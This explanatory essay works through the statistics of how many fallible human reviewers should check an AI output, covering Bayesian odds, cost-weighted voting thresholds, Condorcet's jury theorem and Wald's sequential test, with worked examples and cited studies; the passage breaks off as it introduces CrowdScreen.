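# How many human checks an AI output needs when the raters make mistakes

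## What one human check tells us

Organisations that use AI systems to write code, answer questions, summarise documents or prove theorems often ask people to check the results before anybody relies on them, but those people make mistakes. A reviewer may miss a flaw deep in a dull calculation, or reject good work because the wording looked odd. A second reviewer may catch the mistake and a third may settle a disagreement, but each takes time and money. Statisticians have long studied how many opinions to collect, how to combine them and when to stop, with uses in factory inspection and clinical trials. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, trace the mathematics to Abraham Wald's 1945 work on tests that can stop early. They developed a version for companies that pay many people online to label images, and it applies to AI outputs with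 little change.

These questions matter more in 2026 because AI systems produce candidate results faster than people can check them. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Software teams have the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its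 output with AI. The load per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so any harm had not shown up in those measures. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 code changes that AI agents had submitted to popular projects, though maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a record. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI reviewing removes the load.

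### Outputs, defects and checks

An output is one piece of AI work that somebody must either accept or reject. It is defective if the right decision is to reject it, whatever the reviewers think, and otherwise it is sound. For practical use, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, defines a defect as "whatever the task's owner would send back", such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation. Whether an error makes an output defective depends on the job. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, note that a minor error that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

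A check is one human verdict, pass or fail, on one output. (Some outputs can do without one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any person to read, and the organisation that develops Lean ran it through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes. A letter to a customer has no such checker.)

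Six numbers then describe the situation. The values below are illustrative, and no measurement of people checking AI outputs stands behind them.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Defect rate (d): share of outputs that are defective before any check | 10% |
| False accept rate (a): probability that a rater passes a defective output | 30% |
| False reject rate (r): probability that a rater fails a sound output | 10% |
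| Cost of accepting a defective output | 50 |
| Cost of rejecting a sound output | 5 |
| Cost of one check | 0.2 |

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the unit can be a dollar or an hour. In the example, raters miss defects more often than they invent them, which is plausible where errors are well hidden. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that mathematicians who grade AI proofs complain of crucial mistakes buried deep inside tedious calculations. The example also simplifies by giving every check the same cost. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), an essay on AI in research, observes that a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to check.

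Much of the literature calls the two mistakes "false positives" and "false negatives", but papers differ on which is which. Nie and colleagues treat a valid solution as the positive case, so they call rejecting a sound proof a false negative. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), which tested whether language models can spot faulty database queries, calls the same mistake, flagging a correct query as defective, a false positive. Anyone who puts a "false positive rate" from one of these papers into the other's formulas will swap the two error rates, which matters a lot when the mistakes have costs of 50 and 5. "False accept" and "false reject" avoid the ambiguity because they describe what happened to the output.

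### How far a verdict should move the odds

Odds make the arithmetic short. If 10% of outputs are defective, the odds that a given output is sound are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a verdict is on one kind of output as on the other. A rater in the example passes 90% of sound outputs and 30% of defective ones, so a pass is 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as probable on a sound output. A pass therefore raises the odds that the output is sound from 9:1 to 27:1, leaving a 1 in 28 (3.6%) chance that it is defective. The same rater fails 70% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones, so a fail is 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as probable on a defective output. A fail raises the odds of a defect from 1:9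 to 7:9, which is a 7 in 16 (44%) chance.

A fail from this rater is strong evidence of a defect, much stronger than a pass is of soundness, but a failed output is still more likely to be sound than defective. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. The rater fails 70 of the defective outputs and 90 of the sound ones, so only 70 of the 160 failed outputs are defective. Most of the failed outputs are sound because the rater had so many more sound outputs to misjudge.

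Each further verdict multiplies the odds in the same way, so long as the raters err independently. One pass and one fail, in either order, give odds of soundness of 9 × 3 / 7, or 27 to 7. The chance of a defect is then 21%, about twice what it was before any check. Three passes give odds of 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, and the chance of a defect falls to 0.4%. Li and colleagues use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that each verdict is added to a running score. With natural logarithms, an unchecked output starts at 2.2, each pass adds 1.1 and each fail subtracts 1.9.

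### Why "90% accurate" says so little

The rater in the example correctly passes 90% of sound outputs but also passes 30% of defective ones. The false reject rate counts only mistakes on sound outputs, so a rater can have a low one by passing nearly everything, including most defects.

Overall accuracy makes the problem even harder to see. This rater gives the right verdict on 90% of the sound outputs and 70% of the defective ones. With nine sound outputs for every defective one, the rater's overall accuracy is 88%. Someone who passes every output without opening it would score 90% while catching no defects. Nie and colleagues face the opposite problem in research mathematics, where valid solutions are rare and a verifier that rejects everything looks highly accurate. They therefore cap the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject and, within that cap, try to reject as many invalid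 ones as possible, rather than maximize accuracy.

The meaning of a verdict also depends on the mix of outputs in front of the rater. Here is the same rater, with the same error rates, on four different streams of work:

| Defect rate before the check | Chance of a defect after a pass | Chance of a defect after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 88% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

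A pass on the last stream leaves the output three times as likely to be defective as sound. Nie and colleagues express this as a workload. Their formula for the number of passed candidates per sound one, rewritten in the terms above, is 1 + d·a / ((1 − d)(1 − r)). At a 10% defect rate it gives 1.04, and at 90% it gives 4, so whoever takes over from this rater must go through four passed candidates for each good one. (In their study the first sieve is an AI verifier and human experts take over from it; the arithmetic does not care who does the sieving.)

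A better AI system and a better rater can partly substitute for each other. Halving the false accept rate to 15% lowers the chance that a passed output is defective from 3.6% to 1.8%, while halving the defect rate instead lowers it to 1.7%. Readers therefore need the defect rate of the reviewed work, as well as the reviewer's error rate, to judge how far to trust the outputs that passed.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 problems it raised, a precision of 83.2%. Like the 44% above, precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and it would have been lower if the papers had contained fewer mistakes. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes themselves, the checker found 60% of them.

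### What the checks are for

Accepting an output that has probability p of being defective loses 50p on average, and rejecting it loses 5(1 − p). The two losses are equal at p = 1/11, about 9.1%, so accepting loses less below that threshold and rejecting loses less above it. An unchecked output, at 10%, is just above the threshold and should be rejected. An output that has passed one check, at 3.6%, is well below it and should be accepted. An output with one pass and one fail, at 21%, should be rejected even though it is probably sound.

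Accepting every output unchecked costs 5 per output, and rejecting every output costs 4.5. If one rater checks each output and that rater's verdict is final, the average cost per output is 2.15, less than half the cost of rejecting everything. Of that 2.15, 1.5 comes from the 3% of outputs that are defective but accepted, 0.45 from the 9% that are sound but rejected, and 0.2 from the check itself.

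A second check might lower the total again, or it might cost more than it saves. The general problem is to choose a way of collecting verdicts and acting on them that makes the following sum as small as possible:

expected cost = 50 × P(defective and accepted) + 5 × P(sound and rejected) + 0.2 × expected number of checks

Li and colleagues set up their labelling problem this way. Their basic version gives both kinds of wrong decision the same weight, and a remark adds separate weights for cases like this one. The sum applies both to a vote among a fixed number of raters and to a plan that asks for another opinion only when the first ones leave doubt.

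When the only plan that involves checking is to check each output once, checking is worthwhile in the example only if the defect rate, d, is between about 2% and 22%. The cost per output is 0.7 + 14.5d with one check, 50d if everything is accepted, and 5(1 − d) if everything is rejected. Accepting everything has the lowest cost below that range, and rejecting everything has the lowest cost above it. Plans with several checks widen the range. Lijo reaches a similar lower threshold from a different model, in which a worker takes five minutes on average to find a flaw in a defective draft and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed flaw takes up 600 minutes later. The first minute of searching a defective draft then has about a one-in-five chance of saving 590 minutes, so that minute is worthwhile only if more than 5/590 of drafts, or 0.85%, are defective.

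### Where the arithmetic can fail

These results assume known error rates, which someone has to measure first. The rates also change. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing a flaw depends on how long the worker looks, and workers who overestimate the AI's reliability stop looking sooner. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which shows the mechanism but doesn't prove that people behave the same way. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

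The most important assumption is that the raters judge independently. Three passes lower the chance of a defect to 0.4% only if this holds. If the second and third raters copy the first, the chance stays at 3.6%, the same as after one pass. A related assumption is that all outputs are equally hard to judge, so that every defective one has the same 30% chance of slipping past. But an average of 30% could also come from raters who always catch seven kinds of defect and never catch three others, and then extra passes would not help detect those three.

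The remaining assumption is that a true answer exists, as it does for a sign error. But two competent people can disagree about the tone of a summary, or whether an essay is interesting, without either making a mistake, and a "false accept rate" is then meaningless. Many real cases fall in between. In *To Err Is Human*, the human reviewers and the AI checker each marked which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. The humans chose 86 and the checker 76, with 62 in common, so they agreed on 62 of the 100 mistakes that at least one side marked. Some of the disagreement may be misjudgement, and some probably arises because the word "substantive" doesn't specify how bad a mistake has to be.

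One way to tell a mistake from a difference of opinion is to show the raters each other's reasons. A rater who then says "I missed that" had made a mistake, and more checks would have helped to expose it. If both raters have seen the same facts and still disagree, more checks will only measure how opinion divides. If 60% of readers find an output too blunt, about 60% will still find it too blunt after a thousand verdicts. When the task has an owner, Lijo's definition resolves the disagreement by treating the owner's standard as the true answer. A rater who passes an output the owner would send back has made a mistake, however defensible the rater's own taste. If there is no owner, or several owners want different things, somebody has to write down what counts as a defect before anyone can count errors.

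## A number of checks fixed in advance

An organisation can decide beforehand how many people will check each output, collect all their verdicts, and accept the output if enough of them are passes. Such a plan has two numbers, the number of checks (n) and the number of passes an output needs (k). A majority vote among five raters has n = 5 and k = 3. k equals n if every rater must pass the output, and 1 if a single pass is enough.

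A higher k keeps out more defective outputs but also rejects more sound ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, credit the economists Sah and Stiglitz with the formal version of this trade-off and apply it to panels of AI models. The price of strictness can be steep. In *VERDICT* (2026), four programs read drawings of molecules, and the system gives an answer only if enough of them agree. When two had to agree, it answered for 81.7% of the images and was right on 88.8% of those. When three had to agree, it answered for 52.1% and was right on 98.5%. Requiring all four cut the answers to 22.4% of images without making them any more accurate. (The researchers chose the thresholds on the same images, so new images would probably give somewhat lower accuracy.)

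### The two error rates of a plan

Suppose the raters err independently and share the same error rates, a and r. The number of passes then follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The plan as a whole has a false accept rate and a false reject rate of its own:

P(accept | defective) = sum, for s from k to n, of C(n, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(n − s)

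P(reject | sound) = sum, for s from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, s) × (1 − r)^s × r^(n − s)

Here s is the number of passes, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the n raters give them. For example, a plan might use four checks and accept an output that gets at least three passes. A defective output can get exactly three passes in four ways, each with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, for a total of 7.56%. It gets four passes with probability 0.81%. The plan therefore accepts 8.4% of defective outputs, compared with 30% for a single rater.

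If all n raters must pass the output, the formulas simplify to a^n for accepting a defective output and 1 − (1 − r)^n for rejecting a sound one. With four raters, this rule accepts only 0.8% of defective outputs but rejects 34% of sound ones, because one rater's mistake is enough to reject a sound output.

With the example's defect rate and costs, the expected cost per output is 5 × P(accept | defective) + 4.5 × P(reject | sound) + 0.2n.

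| Plan | Defective outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Cost of checks | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.15 |
| Two checks, both must pass | 9% | 19% | 0.40 | 1.71 |
| Three checks, at least two passes (majority) | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| Three checks, all must pass | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.60 | 1.95 |
| Four checks, at least three passes | 8.4% | 5.2% | 0.80 | 1.45 |
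| Four checks, all must pass | 0.8% | 34.4% | 0.80 | 2.39 |
| Five checks, at least three passes (majority) | 16.3% | 0.9% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| Five checks, at least four passes | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Six checks, at least four passes | 7.0% | 1.6% | 1.20 | 1.62 |
| Seven checks, at least five passes | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.40 | 1.66 |

The best fixed plan uses four checks and accepts the output if at least three pass it, for a total cost of 1.45. Plans with eight or more checks can't beat this, because eight checks cost 1.60 even if they never lead to a mistake. A plan with more checks can also do worse if its pass threshold is badly chosen. Requiring a majority of five raters to pass the output costs more than requiring a majority of three, and both cost more than requiring both of two raters to pass it.

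The winner does not depend on the exact price of a check. Three passes out of four remains the best plan as long as a check costs between about 0.13 and 0.33. Above that range it is better to buy two checks and require both to pass, and above about 0.65 it is better to buy only one. (A fixed plan also pays for the fourth check when the first three verdicts are all passes and have settled the matter, a waste that stopping early avoids.)

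### Where to set the threshold

Nobody has to try every k to find the best one. The break-even chance of a defect, 1 in 11, corresponds to odds of soundness of 10 to 1. An unchecked output starts at 9 to 1, so the verdicts together must multiply the odds by at least 10/9, or about 1.11. With a factor of 3 for each pass and 1/7 for each fail, s passes out of n give a likelihood ratio of

3^s / 7^(n − s)

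With four checks, two passes give 9/49, or 0.18, which is too low, and three passes give 27/7, or 3.9, which is enough, so k should be 3. With five checks, three passes give 27/49, or 0.55, and four passes give 81/7, or 11.6, so k should be 4. For large n, the required share of passes approaches about 64%.

Li and Hai prove the general rule. For independent raters with equal error rates, the best k is the smallest number of passes whose likelihood ratio reaches

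κ = (defect rate × cost of a false accept) / (share of sound outputs × cost of a false reject)

In the example, κ is (0.1 × 50) / (0.9 × 5), which is again 1.11. Results of this kind are older than AI panels. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the best rule for a committee of fixed size choosing between two options.

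A simple majority vote doesn't take κ into account, which matters for outputs that get exactly three passes out of five. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 13 defective ones and 66 sound ones get that score. A majority vote accepts them all, at a cost of about 660 in accepted defects. Rejecting them all would cost about 330 in lost good work, half as much, even though five out of six are sound. Three passes are too few because a false accept costs ten times as much as a false reject. If a false reject also cost 50, κ would be 0.11 and the majority would be right to accept these outputs.

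The best plan in the table requires three approvals out of four, which is also a majority. It works because a two-two tie leads to rejection. If a coin toss settled ties instead, four raters would accept 21.6% of defective outputs and reject 2.8% of sound ones, the same as a majority of three, and the money for the fourth check would be wasted. Textbook treatments of majority voting usually assume an odd number of voters to avoid ties, but *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) shows that the theory does not need that assumption. Ties are useful when one mistake costs ten times as much as the other, because the organisation can settle all of them in the way that risks only the less expensive mistake.

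Krivosheev, Casati and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Paper Screening in Systematic Literature Reviews*, solved the same problem for people. They paid online workers to say whether a scientific paper belonged in a literature review. Wrongly excluding a paper is usually worse than wrongly including it, since an expert will read the included papers anyway. They used the binomial formulas and the ratio of the losses from these two errors to choose how many votes to collect on each paper and how many exclusion votes to require before dropping it, so that the expected loss was as low as possible for a given budget. In their simulations, the loss from majority voting grew with the share of papers that belonged in the review, because majority voting treats the two errors as equally bad.

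The best measurement so far of how much a better threshold reduces losses comes from AI judges. Li and Hai had 28 language models pass or fail items whose true status was known: factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, pieces of code and answers to tricky questions. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, chose thresholds for panels of three to nine voters, and measured the losses on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. The average loss was 60.25 with majority voting and 52.50 with thresholds based on costs, a 13% reduction, although the calculation wrongly treated the models' errors as independent. The reduction may be larger or smaller with human raters, but it requires only knowing their error rates, because the same votes are counted against a different threshold.

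### When a larger majority is a better one

The idea that many fallible judges can make one reliable judge goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. His jury theorem of 1785, the first of a family that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* surveys, concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. If each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently, the majority is right more often as the group grows, and its chance of being wrong shrinks towards zero. If each member is right less than half the time, the majority gets worse as the group grows. The binomial formula gives the speed in both directions:

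| Raters | Each rater wrong 10% of the time | 30% | 45% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% | 43% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% | 41% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 13% | 39% | 71% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5% | 35% | 79% |

The reason is the same as with a slightly biased coin. Either side may lead in a short series of tosses, but in a long series the share of heads settles near the coin's true rate. Similarly, with many raters, the share of wrong verdicts settles near the individual error rate. The majority is right if that share is below one half and wrong if it is above.

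When raters barely beat chance, adding votes reduces the error very slowly. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how unreliable parts can form a reliable whole, gives about 1,400 as the number of votes needed to reduce the error to one in a thousand if each vote is right 55% of the time. That figure comes from a cautious bound. The binomial formula gives about 950, which is still far too many for human raters. Real raters can be this weak. In a study by Krivosheev and colleagues, workers were right 83% of the time on papers about technology but only 59% of the time on medical papers, which had more complicated criteria. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, a majority of five would be right 96% of the time on the technology papers but only 67% of the time on the medical ones, less often than a single worker on a technology paper.

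For checks on AI outputs, the condition must hold separately for defective and for sound outputs. Suppose raters pass 60% of defective outputs and fail 5% of sound ones. At a defect rate of 10%, they are right about 90% of the time overall, well above the one half that Condorcet's theorem requires. But they are right on only 40% of defective outputs, so a majority of fifteen raters would accept 79% of the defects.

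A stricter threshold can rescue these raters. They pass sound outputs far more often than defective ones, 95% against 60%, so a sound output collects visibly more passes. If fifteen of them check each output and it needs at least thirteen passes, they accept 2.7% of defective outputs and reject 3.6% of sound ones. What a well-chosen threshold requires is only that a pass be more probable on a sound output than on a defective one. Beating chance on both kinds is a requirement of the majority rule. (The rescue again assumes that all defective outputs are equally hard to judge.)

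Philosophers have doubted how well Condorcet's result applies outside mathematics. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a tension between its two premises, that the voters are independent and that they are competent. They argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises, but that the more modest conclusion, that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, does not. The modest conclusion is the one that matters for fixed plans of three to seven checks, though extra checks help less than the table shows when raters make the same mistakes.

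### When a second label was worth buying

Interest in these formulas revived when online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it cheap to hire strangers for small tasks. Companies used these workers to label data for training classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, but the labels were often wrong. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) asked whether to pay next for another label on a labeled item or a first label on a new one.

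Under the binomial formula for a majority vote, the gain from adding labellers eventually levels off. If each labeller is right 90% of the time, going from three to eleven adds little. If each is right 70% of the time, going from one to three raises the accuracy of the label to 78%. When labellers differ in skill, a vote that counts them equally may be only slightly more accurate than the best one alone, or even less accurate. A majority of three people who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time is right 90.2% of the time. If they are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the majority is right 91% of the time, so it would be better to ask only the best one.

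In the experiments, a learning program bought labels for examples from 12 datasets. The true labels were known, but the program received them with random mistakes added. On a dataset of mushrooms with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, buying more labels for the old examples beat buying new examples, even when the new examples themselves were free. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, buying new examples was better, because repeated labelling soon made the 50 labels nearly perfect and the program then had too little to learn from. When an example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on eleven datasets and tied on the twelfth. The advantage grew as examples became more expensive relative to labels. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues,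 2010) reported new experiments on eight datasets with a different measure of accuracy and reached largely the same conclusions.

The mistakes in these experiments were simulated, independent of each other and equally likely on every item. The paper lists these assumptions as a limitation and notes that real labellers would probably differ in skill and share errors. The results also come from training classifiers, which is different from checking AI outputs. A classifier can learn well from data with some wrong labels because the correct ones outweigh them, so buying many single labels is an alternative to checking each item twice. When a contract goes to a client, correct verdicts on other contracts don't make up for a wrong verdict on that one. The lesson that still holds is that a second opinion helps most when the first is fairly unreliable and the item itself is expensive.

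### Cancelling the checks that would be outvoted

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025, since revised) starts from a target for accuracy instead of a price for mistakes. It finds the smallest odd number of raters whose majority is wrong with at most a chosen probability. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time and the tolerance is 10%, nine raters are needed. If each is wrong 10% of the time and the tolerance is 1%, five are needed. The paper also proves that adding two raters to an odd number never makes the majority worse if the individual error rate is at most one half, and always does if it is higher, so the search makes sense only in the first case. This approach is convenient when nobody can put a price on a mistake, but it uses a single error rate and a single tolerance, so it cannot give more weight to one kind of mistake than the other.

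The main proposal is to plan a generous number of checks and then cancel some before anyone does them. Verdicts that disagree with the majority are called minority reports. If a platform can forecast which planned checks will produce minority reports, it can cancel them and save the fee. Suppose each planned verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a forecast flags half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the right ones. Cancelling the flagged checks removes 18% of the work and lowers the error rate among the rest from 20% to 12%. If the plan had five checks, the chance of a wrong result falls slightly, from 5.8% to 5.3%, even when every tie counts as an error. Flagging more checks may raise that chance, because it leaves too few votes for the majority to correct the remaining mistakes.

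The test of this used two collections of street photographs made for self-driving cars. A professional labelling platform gathered new answers to simple questions, such as whether the object in a frame is a person. The first collection had 196,446 tasks, about a million answers and 94 annotators, and the second had 16,000 tasks, about 176,000 answers and 18 annotators. In both, the ambiguity of the picture and the skill of the annotator helped predict who would disagree with the majority.

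They then simulated the cancellations on the record of the larger collection. After 36 hours of ordinary work, the program began to cancel checks with a high predicted risk of disagreement, updating its predictions every hour. It cancelled checks only on tasks that already had at least three verdicts, with no more than a fifth of them in the minority. It could cancel 35% of the checks, or about 92 hours of labour, and according to the abstract more than 99.9% of the majority labels stayed the same. However, the results section gives the 99.9% figure for a smaller saving of 22%. For the 35% saving it gives an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Cancelling the same share of checks at random did worse. With daily instead of hourly updates, the saving was only about 13%.

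These annotators disagreed with the majority only 4.2% of the time, on questions that took them 0.9 seconds each. With five to twelve answers per task, dropping some answers would not have changed most majorities, which makes the saving of a third less impressive. People who review legal briefs or mathematical proofs will disagree with colleagues more often, and there will be fewer past verdicts for predicting who will disagree.

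The more serious limitation is that the 99.9% measures agreement with the full majority vote, not with the truth. In their theory, Liao and colleagues define a minority report as a wrong verdict, but in the data they can only observe which verdicts lost the vote. They acknowledge this and argue that a platform would have used the majority label anyway. That's a fair defence if the aim is to reproduce an existing process more cheaply. In the example, though, a majority of five accepts 16.3% of defective outputs, so a cancellation policy that preserved every majority verdict would score 100% and still accept the same defective outputs.

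Cancelling the checks that are forecast to disagree with the majority would also remove some of the best evidence of a defect. When three out of five raters pass a defective output, the two who fail it are right, but their checks would be cancelled if the forecast were perfect. The output would then go to the client with three passes and no fails, which suggests a 0.4% chance of a defect, when all five verdicts would have put it at 17%.

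## Deciding after each verdict whether to ask for another

The three-of-four plan accepts any output with three passes and rejects any output with two fails, so any verdicts after that can't change the decision. If the raters work one after another, the organisation can stop as soon as either happens, without knowing the raters' error rates. A sound output then takes 3.23 checks on average and a defective one 2.70, which lowers the overall mean from 4 to 3.18. The decisions are the same as if all four raters had checked, so the error rates don't change, but the cost per output falls from 1.45 to 1.29.

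The plan still sometimes stops when the evidence is mixed. After two passes and two fails, the chance of a defect is 38%. The plan rejects such an output, with an average loss of 3.1 from discarding good work, even though another verdict would add only 0.2. A better rule would be to ask for more verdicts while the evidence is mixed and stop once it is strong.

### Wald's test

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the organisation updates the running score from the first section after each verdict. A pass adds ln 3, or 1.10, and a fail subtracts ln 7, or 1.95. The score starts at zero instead of 2.2 because the test leaves out the defect rate. The organisation accepts the output when the score reaches an upper boundary, rejects it when the score reaches a lower one, and asks for another check while the score is between them.

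The boundaries come from two targets: the share of defective outputs that the test may accept, α, and the share of sound outputs that it may reject, β. Wald's approximate formulas are

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

With both targets at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or 2.94 and −2.94. Three sequences of verdicts then run as follows:

| Verdicts | Score after each verdict | Result |
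|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass | 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 | accept after three |
| pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, pass | 1.1, −0.8, 0.3, 1.3, 2.4, 3.5 | accept after six |
| fail, pass, fail, fail | −1.9, −0.8, −2.8, −4.7 | reject after four |

The three-of-four plan would have accepted the second output after four verdicts and rejected the third after three. Wald's test continues past those points because the score has not yet reached a boundary.

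The formula for the upper boundary works because any sequence of verdicts that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable on a sound output as on a defective one. Summed over all such sequences, this means the test accepts sound outputs at least 19 times as often as defective ones. If it accepts 95% of sound outputs, it can accept at most 5% of defective ones. The lower boundary follows from the same argument with the roles exchanged. The formulas are approximate because the score usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, and the amount by which it passes is extra evidence. In the example the jumps are large, so the test does better than its targets, accepting 3.4% of defective outputs and rejecting 1.8% of sound ones.

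A similar argument gives the expected number of checks. The average distance that the score travels equals the average change per check times the average number of checks. On a sound output, the average change is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.79. On a defective one it is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 1.95 = −1.03. If the score stopped exactly at a boundary, the averages would be

checks on a sound output ≈ [(1 − β) × upper + β × lower] / 0.79

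checks on a defective output ≈ [α × upper + (1 − α) × lower] / (−1.03)

These give 3.3 and 2.6 checks. The exact figures are higher, at 4.1 and 3.7, because the score overshoots the boundaries. The approximation would be closer with weaker raters, whose verdicts move the score in smaller steps.

By comparison, the smallest fixed plan that keeps both error rates below 5% needs seven checks and at least five passes. As Li and colleagues summarise, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that a test with two flat boundaries needs the fewest checks on average among all tests, fixed or sequential, with error rates at least as low. This holds for both sound and defective outputs.

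The guarantee applies to the average number of checks. An individual output can need many more if its verdicts are mixed, because the score can then stay between the boundaries for a long time. In the example, about 2.4% of outputs need more than nine checks. The proof also assumes that the error rates are known and that raters make mistakes independently. If raters share their mistakes, the score overstates the evidence.

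### Adding prices and a cap

Wald's formulas start from error targets, but the example has prices. The prices lead to a rule directly if one works backwards from the last check, a method called dynamic programming. Suppose an output has probability p of being defective and no checks remain. The organisation then takes the cheaper decision, which costs 50p or 5(1 − p). With one check left, it compares that loss with the price of the check plus the average loss afterwards. Knowing the best choice with one check left, it can work out the best choice with two, and so on. If V(p, m) is the smallest expected cost with m checks left, then

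V(p, m) = the smallest of 50p, 5(1 − p), and 0.2 + P(pass) × V(p after a pass, m − 1) + P(fail) × V(p after a fail, m − 1)

Li and colleagues use the same recursion, with the log-likelihood ratio in place of p. A computer solves it once, before any rater starts work, and produces a table of when to stop. For the running example it gives these costs, next to those of the best fixed plan of the same size:

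| Most checks allowed | Best fixed plan | Best rule that can stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
| No limit | – | 1.05 |

With a cap of four, the best rule is the three-of-four plan with early stopping. A higher cap can't raise the cost the way a larger fixed plan can, because only the doubtful outputs use the extra checks.

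The rule without a cap uses more checks than the three-of-four plan, 4.2 per output instead of 3.2. It makes up for that by accepting only 3.8% of defective outputs and rejecting only 0.6% of sound ones. Checking continues while the chance of a defect is between about 0.85% and 88%. The range is so wide because a check costs little compared with either mistake. Wald's test with 5% targets costs 1.06 here, almost as little as the optimum. That is partly luck, because the targets were set without considering prices and happened to suit these.

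With a cap on checks, the range in which another check is worth buying shrinks as the checks run out. With one left, the range is only the 2% to 22% found earlier. For example, an output with one pass and two fails has odds of 0.55 to 1 of being sound, and it should be accepted only at 10 to 1 or better. Three more passes would raise the odds to 14.9 to 1, but two would raise them only to 5 to 1. If fewer than three checks remain, no run of verdicts can change the decision, so the organisation should reject the output and save the money. Similarly, an output with two passes and no fails is worth checking again if at least two checks remain. If only one remains, even a fail would leave the odds at 11.6 to 1, still high enough to accept.

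Li and colleagues prove that the boundaries never move apart as the number of verdicts grows, and that they meet at the cap, where the organisation has to decide. Without a cap they are flat, as in Wald's test, because the number of checks still available never shrinks. A low cap can reduce accuracy considerably when raters are weak and checks are cheap. In a simulation with 50 workers of varied quality, where a label cost 1/4096 as much as a mistake, raising the cap from five to 20 increased accuracy from 85.7% to 97.7%, with 14.5 labels on average at the higher cap.

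The calculations so far ignore waiting time. If each rater takes a day, six checks in a row take six days. The uncapped rule in the example never stops before the third verdict, so an organisation can order the first three checks together and the rest one at a time without increasing the total. This cuts the average number of rounds from 4.2 to 2.2.

### CrowdScreen's grid

It is not always possible to put a price on a mistake. In *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) report that customers of a commercial crowdsourcing platform they worked with found this very hard, though they could usually name a tolerable error rate. Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues start from such a rate in *CrowdScreen*. They look for the plan with the fewest expected questions that keeps the average error below that rate and never asks more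 than a set number of people about one item.

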